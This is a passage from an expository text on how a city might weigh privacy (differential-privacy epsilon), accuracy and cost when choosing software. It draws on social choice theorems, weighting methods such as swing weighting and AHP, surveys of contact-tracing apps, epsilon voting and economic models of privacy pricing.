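Ranking by product also depends on where each scale has its zero. Accuracy and error rate carry the same information, since 86% right is 14% wrong, but zero accuracy is 100% error. Suppose the city gives ε an exponent of one-half and the others an exponent of 1. If it maximises accuracy ÷ (√ε × cost), A is best, at 1.24, against 0.72 for C and 0.57 for D. If it minimises error × √ε × cost, D is best, at 1,581, against 1,680 for C and 1,697 for A.

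### Why the other rules fail

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, explains why so few rules escape the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved its most famous result in 1951. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies it to choices between scientific theories, with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity taking the place of voters. For the city's objectives, the conditions are:

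- **Unrestricted domain.** Whatever order each objective puts the options in, the rule produces a complete and consistent overall ranking.
- **Weak Pareto.** An option that is better than another on every objective ranks higher.
- **Independence.** How two options rank against each other depends only on how the objectives order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no objective on which being better always means ranking higher overall.

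With three or more options, no rule satisfies all four. Counting columns, for instance, can rank options in a cycle. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants, whose levels are 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two pollutants get worse from the first year to the second, and two get worse from the second to the third, but two are better in the third year than in the first.

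Arrow's rules use only the order of the options on each objective. The economist Amartya Sen asked what happens if they can also use the figures. Independence then requires the ranking of two options to depend only on those two options' figures. A further condition requires the ranking to stay the same when one objective's figures are converted to an equally good scale. Which scales are equally good depends on the kind of measurement. Temperature has an interval scale, because Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both unit and zero. Weight has a ratio scale, because kilograms and pounds differ only in unit.

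| Changes allowed in each column | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Any stretching that keeps the order | One objective dictates |
| A new unit and a new zero, separately for each column | One objective dictates |
| A new unit, separately for each column, with negative figures possible | One objective dictates |
| A new unit, separately for each column, with positive figures only | Weighted product |
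| A new zero for each column, but the same change of unit for all | Weighted sum |

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices remain meaningful for different kinds of environmental measurement, and Welsch summarises their findings. Except for the first row, which is Arrow's theorem, the table assumes a continuous ranking, so tiny changes in the figures cannot reverse a clear preference. The last row also assumes that improving any one objective always makes an option better, and that if two options have equal figures on some objectives, those figures do not affect how the two compare.

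The city's range-normalised score does not depend on any column's unit or zero point, and no single objective determines the ranking. The score can have both properties because it violates independence. In the option F example, the order of C and D changed even though their figures did not.

*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a short proof for the third row, and two objectives are enough to show its main idea. Suppose the city scores each option by its improvement on the current system, so scores can be negative. By changing units, the city can turn any option that gains privacy and loses accuracy into any other such option, however small the gain or large the loss. The rule must therefore rank all such options the same way against the current system. If it ranks them all above the current system, the slightest gain in privacy outweighs any loss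 of accuracy, and privacy dictates the choice.

The rule might instead rank every mixed option below the current system, whichever objective improves. Then it must also rank a loss on either objective alone below the current system. By continuity, some small loss of privacy is less bad than a one-point loss of accuracy, and some tiny loss of accuracy is less bad than that loss of privacy. But changing the accuracy unit can turn the one-point loss into the tiny one, so the tiny loss would also have to be worse than the loss of privacy, which is a contradiction.

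The argument fails when all the figures are positive, because there are no gains and losses on either side of a fixed zero. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that in this case a continuous rule that satisfies weak Pareto and is unaffected by changes of unit must be a weighted product. Taking the logarithm of every figure turns a change of unit into adding a constant to a column. A continuous ranking that these constants don't affect must be a weighted sum of the logarithms, which ranks options the same way as a weighted product of the original figures.

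Some of the exponents may be zero, but they must all be positive if the city requires that an improvement on a single objective always counts. That requirement cannot be met once figures of exactly zero are allowed, because a zero in one column makes the whole product zero even if another figure improves.

### How much the theorems settle

ε and cost have natural zeros and are never negative, so the weighted product is open to the city, subject to the doubt about whether to use accuracy or error. Adding an objective of another type would make matters harder. Welsch gives the example of water quality indices that combine temperature with pollutant loads. To avoid contradictions, such an index would have to ignore either the temperature or the pollutants. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss this problem for broad ideas such as welfare and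 democracy, and propose a qualitative framework for comparing across dimensions.

Some philosophers doubt that Arrow's theorem applies to criteria. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects to the unrestricted domain condition. Voters can change their minds about candidates, but a simple theory cannot become a complicated one. With seven theories and two criteria, the condition requires a rule to handle over two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in Morreau's simplified model of science. The city's case is similar, because each option's design fixes its ε, so A will always be more private than D. Only the letters can change the accuracy column.

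Morreau then partly restores the limit. If one rule has to serve for many choices between different theories, the variety comes back, and a related theorem applies. Morreau leaves open whether real science has enough variety for this. A city that buys new software every few years and wants one rule for all its purchases is in much the same position, so the objection helps it less than it helps someone judging a single table.

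Okasha accepts the conditions of Arrow's theorem and avoids its impossibility result through better measurement. If each criterion has its own ratio scale, we can make percentage comparisons, such as "10% less scope but 15% more accurate". In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) defends this approach against the objection that criteria need a shared scale, citing Weymark and Tsui's result as the disproof. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, still describes the debate as one over whether social choice is the right model for theory choice.

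Avoiding Arrow's result leaves many acceptable rules, a problem that matters more to the city than the dispute does. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose work started the discussion, held that scientists can agree on the criteria and still rationally weigh them differently. Okasha concedes that having many acceptable rules leads back to Kuhn's view. Under the theorem about positive figures, the city must multiply them, but it can use any exponents, and equal exponents have no special status.

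A weighted sum is safe when all the columns have a common unit. Welsch mentions pollutants that can be converted to one scientifically. Ten tonnes of nitrogen feed about as much unwanted plant growth in water as one tonne of phosphorus, so the two amounts count equally. No experiment can provide a similar rate between ε and dollars.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations publishes to compare countries, is a well-known public index with equal weights. It combines scores for life expectancy, education and income per head, each with a weight of one-third. Until 2010 it was the ordinary average of the three scores, and since then it has been the cube root of their product.

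Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list reasons for such a change. The product is more robust to changes of scale, gives less credit for further gains on an already strong score, and penalises unequal scores. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same ordinary average as one with 0.7 on everything, but the cube root of the product of its scores is 0.62 rather than 0.7.

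The index scores life expectancy from 20 to 85 years and the logarithm of income from $100 to $75,000. Because these limits are fixed, adding a country cannot reverse the order of two others the way F reversed C and D. The upper limits don't affect the ranking either, because the index multiplies the scores, so raising 85 to 90 would shrink every country's score by the same factor. The lower limits can still affect it, because they determine where zero is.

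Critics object to what the equal weights imply. The formula gives the extra income per head that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy as

income × ln(income/100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20).

In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, this comes to about $58 a year. In one with $50,000 and 80 years, it is about $5,200. Equal weights on the three scores therefore imply that a year of life is worth about 90 times as much in the rich country. An ordinary average of the same scores would give about $102 for the poor country, so the move to a product made the problem worse by lowering the value placed on a year of life there.

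The usual reply is that the index measures achievement and was not meant to put a price on life. An extra dollar also does more for a poor person, and as a share of income the gap is much smaller, about 6% against 10%. Giving health, education and income the same weight is then an open value judgement that all three matter equally. This is a fair answer if people only read the index as a summary, but it is weaker if a government treats its ranking as a target. A poor country could then raise its score by closing clinics if that raised incomes by $60 a head for each year of life lost. The city's software score is a target from the start because its purpose is to choose an option.

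### Letting a program set the weights

If equal weights are arbitrary, a computer could look for better ones. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) describes a system that does this while it learns. One part rewrites people's records, another uses the rewritten records to make a prediction, such as whether someone has a high income, and a third tries to work out each person's sex from them. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the prediction errors, the failure to hide a person's sex, and the gap between the shares of men and women who get the favourable prediction. Privacy here means that an attacker who sees the system's predictions can do little better than guess a person's sex, so the ideal attacker accuracy is 50% and there is no ε.

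Trying 21 values for each weight would take 9,261 training runs, or over ten days on the largest dataset. The search instead makes 50 updates and was more than 50 times faster on that dataset. At each update, it is supposed to raise each weight according to that term's share of the total, so that training focuses most on the biggest remaining problem.

The shares depend on units, as the Dutch pollution figures did. The fairness term, the gap between men and women, can never exceed 1. The privacy term, for hiding a person's sex, uses logarithms and can never fall below about 1.39. The calculation therefore always counts privacy as a bigger problem than fairness, even if privacy is perfect and fairness is as bad as it can be.

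The update rule may then cancel much of this, because it is a version of Adam, a standard training method that divides each step by the recent size of the signal behind it. If the three shares stayed constant, Adam would raise all three weights by nearly the same amount, whatever the shares were, so weights that started equal would stay almost equal.

The more important value judgement comes after the search, in the choice of limits for the threshold method. Ekanayake and colleagues kept runs in which the gap between men and women was at most 5 percentage points and the attacker was right at most 65% of the time. If no runs met both limits, they kept the closest ones. They then reported the five most accurate of the runs they had kept.

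On a US survey of medical spending, the limits give a different answer from the one that the researchers draw. These are the results for their system and for a simpler method that adds random noise to the data:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women (points) | Attacker's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with automatic weights | 97.6 | 12.6 | 57.2 |
| Random noise | 94.3 | 1.8 | 60.4 |

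Neither method dominates the other. Ekanayake and colleagues present their system's result as the optimal trade-off, but on average it exceeds their own 5-point fairness limit by more than 7 points, while the noise method meets both limits. Both methods would have met a 15-point fairness limit on average, and their system would then have been preferable for its higher accuracy.

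## Asking people how much privacy matters

The researchers chose the 5-point fairness limit themselves, and a council might want a different one. The city could ask officials or residents instead. Analysts either ask people to state their weights or infer them from people's choices.

### Swing weighting

Answers to the question "How important is privacy, from 0 to 100?" are hard to use. In a weighted sum, a weight stands for the value of moving an objective from its worst level to its best, so people need to know both levels before they answer. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker who says that salary matters most but would not take a worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks.

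Swing weighting builds those levels into the question. An official who has to choose between the city's four Pareto-optimal options would go through these steps:

1. She imagines an option with the worst figure in every column: an ε of 10, an accuracy of 70% and a cost of $90,000.
2. She picks the one column that she would most like to move to its best figure. She chooses privacy, which takes ε from 10 to 0.5, and gives this improvement 100 points.
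3. She ranks the other improvements and scores them against the first. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% gets 80 points, and cutting the cost from $90,000 to $50,000 gets 20.
4. She divides each score by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

With these weights and privacy scored on ε, C wins with 0.71, ahead of B with 0.55, A with 0.53 and D with 0.50.

She can then check what her weights imply. She gave the accuracy improvement four times as many points as the cost improvement, so 20 percentage points of accuracy are worth $160,000 a year to her. With 50,000 letters a year, that is $16 for each letter that no longer goes astray. If this seems too much, she should change her scores. Trade-off weighting, a related method, starts from such comparisons. An analyst might ask her what ε would make 90% accuracy just as good as 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.5. Her weights imply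 an answer of 8.1.

She can choose the privacy scale in a similar way, by naming the ε whose value to her is halfway between the values of 10 and 0.5. An answer of about 5 supports scoring privacy on ε itself, and an answer of about 2 supports scoring it on the logarithm of ε.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses ratios. The official compares the objectives in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose she considers privacy 2 times as important as accuracy, accuracy 3 times as important as cost, and privacy 4 times as important as cost. Each row of the table compares one objective with all three:

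| | Privacy | Accuracy | Cost | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Cost | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Her answers don't quite fit together, because 2 × 3 is 6 and she said 4. Saaty's consistency check measures the mismatch with the index

(λ − n)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of objectives and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals n if all the ratios agree. With three objectives, λ = 1 + r + 1/r, where r is the cube root of (2 × 3)/4. This gives a λ of 3.018 and an index of 0.009. Saaty divides the index by its average for random answers, which is 0.58 for three objectives, and accepts results up to 0.1. The official's result is 0.016, so she passes. If she had called privacy and cost equally important, the result would have been 0.32, and the analyst would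 have asked her to reconsider.

The check is lenient, since any whole number from 3 to 9 for privacy against cost would have passed, giving privacy weights between 0.53 and 0.64. It also detects only contradictions between answers. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) note that the comparisons usually leave out the ranges over which the objectives vary. An official could therefore consistently call privacy twice as important as accuracy without knowing whether ε varies from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 0.6. The 1–9 scale also caps the weights. With ten objectives, no weight can exceed 0.5, even for someone who cares about almost nothing but privacy.

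### How stable stated weights are

Swing weights apply only to the ranges that people had in mind, and those ranges would shrink if the supplier withdrew D. To keep the same trade-off rates, the official would have to change her weights to 0.32 for privacy, 0.55 for accuracy and 0.13 for cost, and C would still win. If she kept her old weights, A would narrowly win and C would come last, even though she had lost only an option she didn't want.

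When the range of an attribute changes, people tend to adjust its weight by less than the theory requires. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found this by varying the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Researchers express the adjustment as an index, with 1 for the full adjustment and 0 for none. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the published results. Von Nitzsch and Weber's values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34. In five of another team's six experiments, people's weights did not respond to the range.

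The way of asking makes a large difference. Gregory Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compares three methods in two experiments. The range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off weighting. This is good evidence for naming the ranges in the question, but even the best method fell short of 1.

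Adjusting weights too little does not always change the decision. After D is withdrawn, the official would need to make only about a tenth of the full change in her weights for C to win. The error is more serious when a heavily weighted objective barely differs between options. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Normalising stretches the $200 difference across the whole price scale, so the cheapest car wins easily, although the most expensive is better on fuel economy, performance and style. The correct weight for price on that scale would be about 0.18.

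Monat proposes scoring each objective on a fixed range the decision maker already has in mind, such as $4,000 to $6,000 for a television, and then using ordinary importance weights. This assumes that people have such a range and apply it consistently. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results cast some doubt on this assumption, because weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for ranges the experimenters specified.

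Splitting an objective into parts can also change its weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six measures. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight under several methods. The effect was somewhat smaller when they derived weights from people's judgements of whole options.

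Warning people about the effect may not prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, instructed and trained students and local residents who were weighing up how to regulate a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents gave an objective weight in proportion to its number of parts. If residents did this in the letter-sorting city, splitting privacy into debts, illnesses and family matters would raise its weight from one-third to three-fifths. Whoever drafts the questionnaire could therefore influence the outcome just by dividing an objective into more parts.

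But some of the evidence for a splitting bias comes from group averages, which can mislead. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over many people drift towards equal weights, so splitting an objective can raise its average weight even if the average describes no individual's behaviour. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), splitting an objective raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. Averaging thousands of residents' weights could therefore bring the city back to nearly equal weights, even if few residents wanted them.

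One explanation, proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough towards their own views. But Marttunen and colleagues found no tendency towards equal weights in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They did find signs that the way analysts grouped the objectives affected the weights.

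Pöyhönen compared five weighting methods in an online experiment and found that they gave different weights, though all are meant to measure the same thing. She attributes this to people often knowing only the order of their priorities and picking numbers that suit the method. Someone who cares most about privacy, then accuracy, then cost might answer 100, 90 and 80 when scoring down from 100, but 30, 20 and 10 when scoring up from 10. The privacy weight is 0.37 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Pöyhönen recommends combining several methods and letting people revise their answers after seeing the results.

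Another problem with weights on ε is that ε stands in for the harms people care about, such as a neighbour learning about their debts. Marttunen and colleagues cite a study of pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emissions compared with the illness those emissions cause. They also report some evidence that social and environmental objectives get more weight than economic ones, perhaps because they seem more ethical, especially if the questions do not make the consequences clear. A resident asked to weigh "privacy" against "cost" may be expressing their values more than deciding about letters.

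### Inferring weights from choices

In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between complete packages without having to state any weights, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices. Several research teams used this method during the COVID-19 pandemic to study contact-tracing apps, which warn users who have been near an infected person.

Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, surveyed a representative sample of 900 Dutch people. Each respondent made 14 choices between two apps, with the option of taking neither. The apps differed in six features, including a monthly payment and the size of gatherings that users could attend. The model gives each feature a value, and an app's total value V is their sum. The probability of choosing app 1 over app 2 is then

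exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)).

On average, respondents valued being allowed to attend gatherings of ten people instead of three at 0.56. If two apps differ only in this, the average respondent picks the more permissive one 64% of the time. But the values varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.27. If the values follow a bell curve, about a third of respondents would prefer the limit of three.

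Jonker and colleagues held privacy constant because any Dutch app had to meet European privacy law. They predicted that between 59% and 66% of people would use an app, depending on its features. A quarter of respondents, 226 people, never chose an app. Two-thirds of them worried about security, compared with 38% of those who always chose one. Surveys of this kind can reveal least about the people with the strongest objections, because the answers of people who always refuse do not show what would persuade them. The model therefore counts the 226 as certain to refuse.

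In Japan, Bito, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Citizens' Preferences for Combined Contact Tracing App Features*, did vary privacy. Two groups of 500 people ranked nine apps in order of preference. The first group imagined an app from the government, and the second an app from a company. The table shows how much each feature contributed to the rankings:

| Feature | Levels | Government app (%) | Company app (%) |
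|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data outside the app | None, infection control only, or broad use including advertising | 42.6 | 45.9 |
| Public benefit | Unknown, infections halved, or infections and hospital stays halved | 29.5 | 32.9 |
| Personal health benefit | Warning only, or also priority tests and examinations | 22.7 | 14.0 |
| Monthly discount coupon | None, 500 yen or 1,500 yen (about $11) | 5.3 | 7.2 |

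Privacy seems to matter most, but these percentages depend on the range of levels offered for each feature, as swing weights do. Each percentage is the gap between a feature's most and least popular levels, as a share of the total of all four gaps. The gap for data use would probably have been smaller if broad use had not included advertising, and the percentage for money might have been much higher if the coupon had been worth 15,000 yen.

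British results were less favourable to privacy. *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020) found that people preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one. Reminding some of them about data breaches did not significantly change their choices. The researchers suggest that trust in the health service eased people's concerns. If so, a privacy weight from a survey about a hospital may not apply to a tax office, even when the data and ε are the same.

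Conjoint models usually assume that each person's weights stay constant, too. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) tested this by asking people how likely they were to accept a COVID-19 vaccine with a given price, risk and effectiveness. Models with constant weights did not fit the answers, but a model that gave extra weight to a vaccine's worst feature did better. The worst-shortfall rule goes further and judges an option only by its worst shortfall, so it may describe some people's judgements better than a weighted sum does.

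### Privacy against accuracy and benefit

Kaptchuk, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?*, surveyed 4,615 Americans about accuracy, privacy and health benefits. In the first of two surveys, 789 people, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and race, considered apps with different flaws. They were less willing to install an app that sometimes missed an exposure than one that gave false alarms or might leak data. After adjusting for differences between respondents, the odds of accepting an app were 65% higher with false alarms than with missed exposures, although an overall accuracy figure would weight the two errors equally.

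Respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 had 5.6 times the odds of accepting an app with errors, although this estimate is rough (95% interval 2.4 to 13). Democrats had 2.7 times Republicans' odds of accepting an app with privacy risks. Redmiles, who worked on the survey, has likewise reported that Democrats focused on accuracy and Republicans on privacy. If privacy weights differ this much between parties, the city's average could depend on the party mix of its sample.

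The second survey gave 3,826 online workers specific figures. Each 1% reduction in infections raised the odds of a "yes" by about 5%, while each percentage-point drop in missed exposures or false alarms raised them by about 1%. Most respondents saw only one of these quantities vary, so the estimates come from comparing different groups rather than from people trading infections against accuracy.

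The privacy results are harder to interpret. Some respondents estimated the risk of a leak themselves, and the median guess was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Others read that the risk was 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, all far higher than the median guess, yet the two groups were about equally willing to install the app. Among those who read a figure, willingness did vary with its size. People may judge a risk mainly by comparing it with other risks they have just seen, which would make it hard to derive a trade-off rate from a single question.

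Kaptchuk and colleagues also warn that people tend to overstate what they will do. In Bito and colleagues' survey, only about 12% of respondents were using the contact-tracing app that Japan's government had already released.

### Calibrating a trade-off for web search

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, used a survey to set a trade-off rate between privacy and usefulness. A search engine gives better results if it knows things about the user, such as age or past searches, but each extra fact makes the user easier to identify. Their score for a set of facts is

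F = U − λC.

U is the usefulness of the facts, measured as the number of bits by which they reduce uncertainty about which page the user wants. C is the privacy cost, which combines an attacker's chance of guessing who the user is with how sensitive people consider each fact. λ is the trade-off rate, the number of bits of usefulness that make up for one unit of privacy cost.

To estimate λ, Krause and Horvitz surveyed 1,451 people at Microsoft. Respondents rated the sensitivity of sharing their location at different levels of detail, from region to street address. They also said how much search would have to improve before they would share information at each level of sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz counted a doubling of search performance as one bit and a fourfold improvement as two, which let them match each level of location detail to a number of bits. They used search records from 9,523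 volunteers to measure how much each level, up to the ZIP code, helped an attacker identify someone. Fitting the two sets of figures to each other gave a λ of about 5.12.

At this rate, the best set they found contained seven of the 31 available facts, including age group and whether the user had made the same search before. These gave about 1.4 of the roughly 1.9 bits that the facts could provide in total. Collecting every topic that a user had read about scored far worse, because a full list of interests often identifies a person.

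The survey supports the exact value of λ only weakly. If an attacker became certain of a user's identity, the privacy cost would rise by about one unit, so the rate implies that users would accept this for 5.12 bits, or search that is 35 times better, but the largest improvement in the survey was fourfold. The respondents worked for a company that ran a search engine, and they were told that the company would use the data for one search and then discard it. They might have answered differently about an archive of letters that a city keeps for years.

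But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate. The trade-off curve has a sharp bend where λ is between 1 and 10, and choices there give most of the usefulness with little loss of privacy. If λ were off by a factor of two, the choice would still be near the bend. Similarly, when the city scores privacy on ε and ignores cost, option C wins under a wide range of weights. Rough weights can be good enough when the front has such a bend, so it is worth checking for one before spending money on a better survey.

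### Whose answers count

Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) write in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* that in most uses of differential privacy, the organisation that holds the data chooses one ε for everybody. Because ε is hard to interpret, they propose giving data holders an indicator of the relative risk to each person in the data. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public register of the choices organisations make, so that practitioners can learn from one another.

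The letter-sorting city could consult several groups. These weights are invented, and the last column scores privacy on ε:

| Group | Privacy | Accuracy | Cost | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose letters are in the archive | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A |
| People who will write in future | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | D |
| Taxpayers | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | D |
| Average of the three | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | C |

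The average favours C, which is no group's first choice, while a vote with one ballot per group would favour D. Counting the groups equally is also a choice of weights, but for people. If the city counted individuals instead, a small group in the archive would have very little influence, although its members bear all the privacy risk. Small groups can also be harmed by lost accuracy. Kaul and Mukherjee (2024), in *Equitable differential privacy*, are concerned that accuracy losses matter most for small and marginalised groups, whose members would be outvoted in most surveys of the general public.

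*Choosing Epsilon for Privacy as a Service* (2019) predicts that people in the data will overstate their need for privacy, and analysts their need for accuracy, if they face no penalty for it. Suppose three residents want ε values of 1, 4 and 10, and the city uses the average, 5. The resident who wants 4 can get it by claiming to want 1. If the city uses the median instead, the result is 4, and the resident who wants 1 cannot lower it by asking for 0.1.

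Kohli and Laskowski (2018), in *Epsilon Voting*, studied how the people in a dataset could vote on ε. Each person reports the ε they want, and a procedure combines the reports into a single value. Kohli and Laskowski wanted the procedure to be truthful (nobody gains by misreporting), anonymous (all voters are treated alike) and responsive to the votes. It also had to keep the votes private, since a request for a very small ε may suggest that the voter has something to hide.

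If voters can have any preferences, the only procedures that meet these requirements are "randomized dictatorships with phantoms". A phantom is a value that the designer adds to the ballots in advance. The procedure then picks one ballot or phantom at random, so at most one voter affects the result. This is fair in that every voter has the same chance of being picked, but few councils would want to set ε by lottery.

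Better procedures become possible if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite ε and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. These procedures include generalised versions of the median. For example, if the city adds several phantom ballots at ε = 1, the median stays near 1 unless a large share of voters want something else.

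The official from the swing-weighting example does not have single-peaked preferences if she scores privacy on the logarithm of ε. Her scores are then 0.53 for A, 0.46 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.50 for D, so they fall from A to B and rise at C. Suppose the other two voters ask for A's ε of 0.5 and B's ε of 1. If she honestly asks for C's ε of 4, the median is 1 and the city installs B, her least favourite option. If she claims to want 0.5, the median is 0.5 and she gets A, her second choice. The dent in the front that kept weighted sums from choosing B also gives her a reason to lie.

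## Putting a price on privacy

Economists would settle ε with money instead of votes. The city puts a dollar value on what a weaker guarantee gains and on the harm it does, and raises ε until one more unit would cost more than it brings in. The gains are the easier half. If the council pays $2,000 a year for a point of accuracy, or $4 for each letter that no longer goes astray, these are the steps along the front:

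| Step | Extra ε | Value of extra accuracy | Saving in cost | Gain per year | Gain per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | $8,000 | −$10,000 | −$2,000 | −$4,000 |
| A to C | 3.5 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $52,000 | $14,900 |
| C to D | 6 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 | $3,000 |

B drops out at this price, because its four extra points are worth less than the $10,000 they cost. If each unit of ε does the letter-writers $5,000 of harm a year in total, the city should choose C. At $2,000 it should choose D, and at $20,000, A. Finding out which of these figures is right is the hard part.

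### Paying people to take part

One approach is to compensate people for the harm. *Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) models a study that people join only if the analyst pays them enough to cover their extra risk. Suppose a man wrote to the city about his debts, and he would lose $5,000 if his employer found out about them. Even if his letter is not in the data, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the employer finds out some other way. His expected loss without taking part, called his base cost E, is $5 a year.

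If the study can expose him only through its published result, differential privacy means that taking part multiplies the chance of discovery by at most exp(ε). His expected loss is then at most exp(ε) · E, and the analyst owes him the difference:

(exp(ε) − 1) · E.

For the city's options, the formula gives $3.24 a year for A, $8.59 for B and $268 for C. For D it gives about $110,000, which is absurd because he cannot lose more than $5,000. The formula is informative only while exp(ε) times the original probability is below 1.

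The analyst also needs enough accuracy and has a limited budget. Hsu and colleagues work through a study that estimates what share of a population has some trait, to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Their simple error bounds require about 20,000 participants and an ε of at least 0.0083. With $30,000 for compensation, the study is affordable if the base cost is at most $182. They try four kinds of data:

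| Data | Feared event | Loss | Chance without taking part | Base cost E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking habits | Insurer raises premiums | $1,274 | 20% | $254.80 |
| Student records | Move to a lower-paid job | $12,500 | 0.1% | $12.50 |
| Film ratings | Publication of the ratings | $2,500 | 0.01% | $0.25 |
| Anonymous accounts | Exposure of the owner | $100,000 | 0.001% | $1 |

Only the smoking study is unaffordable. People smoke in public, so the insurer has a good chance of finding out anyway, and even a small percentage increase in such a large risk is expensive. The analyst has to pay everyone at the smokers' rate, because if the payment covered only the non-smokers' risk, smokers would stay away and the estimate would be too low.

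This threshold method narrows the choice of ε by setting limits on accuracy and cost, but the analyst still has to decide how much privacy to offer within them. For film ratings, a study with 20,000 participants meets both the accuracy target and the budget at any ε from 0.0083 to about 2.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that a private study can be cheaper than an ordinary one. An ordinary study of film ratings needs as few as 115 people, but they assume that it exposes 1 participant in 500, each of whom loses $2,500. Fair compensation is then $5 per person, or $575 in total. The private study needs 20,000 people, but fair compensation is only a fifth of a cent each, or about $40 in total. These figures leave out the cost of recruiting participants and paying for their time. If that exceeds about 3 cents per person, the private study costs more.

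When the data already exist, there is nobody to recruit, and the model limits the harm to each person instead of limiting the budget. A city that allowed at most $10 of extra expected loss for the man with debts would need exp(ε) − 1 to be at most 2, so ε could be at most ln 3, or about 1.1. Only A and B meet this limit. But the man wrote because he needed help. He never agreed to the extra risk, and the city will not compensate him for it.

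### One level of privacy for everyone

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, consider data that people have to provide, such as census answers. They treat both accuracy and privacy protection as public goods, like street lighting. One person's use of an accurate statistic doesn't make it less accurate for anyone else, and nobody can be prevented from using it. Privacy protection is also shared, because the same ε applies to everybody in the data, whatever level of privacy each person would have chosen.

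The right ε therefore depends on the sum of everyone's gains and losses. In Hsu and colleagues' model, only the analyst's needs and the participants' risks count. Abowd and Schmutte also count the benefits to everyone who uses the statistics or lives under policies based on them. An agency should raise ε until the accuracy gained from one more unit of ε equals the accuracy the public would demand in return for the lost privacy.

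A company left to make this choice would reach a different result. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) models a firm that buys the right to use people's data, starting with those who mind least, and sells one statistic. The customer who values accuracy most pays for it, and everyone else uses the statistic for free, so the firm has no reason to provide more accuracy than that customer will pay for. It therefore buys too little data and supplies too little accuracy, which leaves people with more privacy than is best for society. This conclusion depends on the details of the model, and Abowd and colleagues say that without them the firm could provide either too much privacy or too little.

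Some improvements can be identified without setting any prices. The Census Bureau protects its business statistics before another agency uses them to calculate the national accounts. Abowd and Schmutte argue that the accounts would be more accurate and the businesses better protected if that agency worked with the confidential figures and protected only the final accounts. The current arrangement is therefore dominated, like the city's option E.

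### The school-funding example

Abowd and Schmutte apply their method to a simplified version of Title I, a US programme that gives school districts money for disadvantaged children. A district's grant is the number of eligible children multiplied by an amount per child that depends on the state's spending per pupil. Exact counts could reveal which children are poor, but adding noise to the counts would send some of the money to the wrong districts.

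The calculation has four steps.

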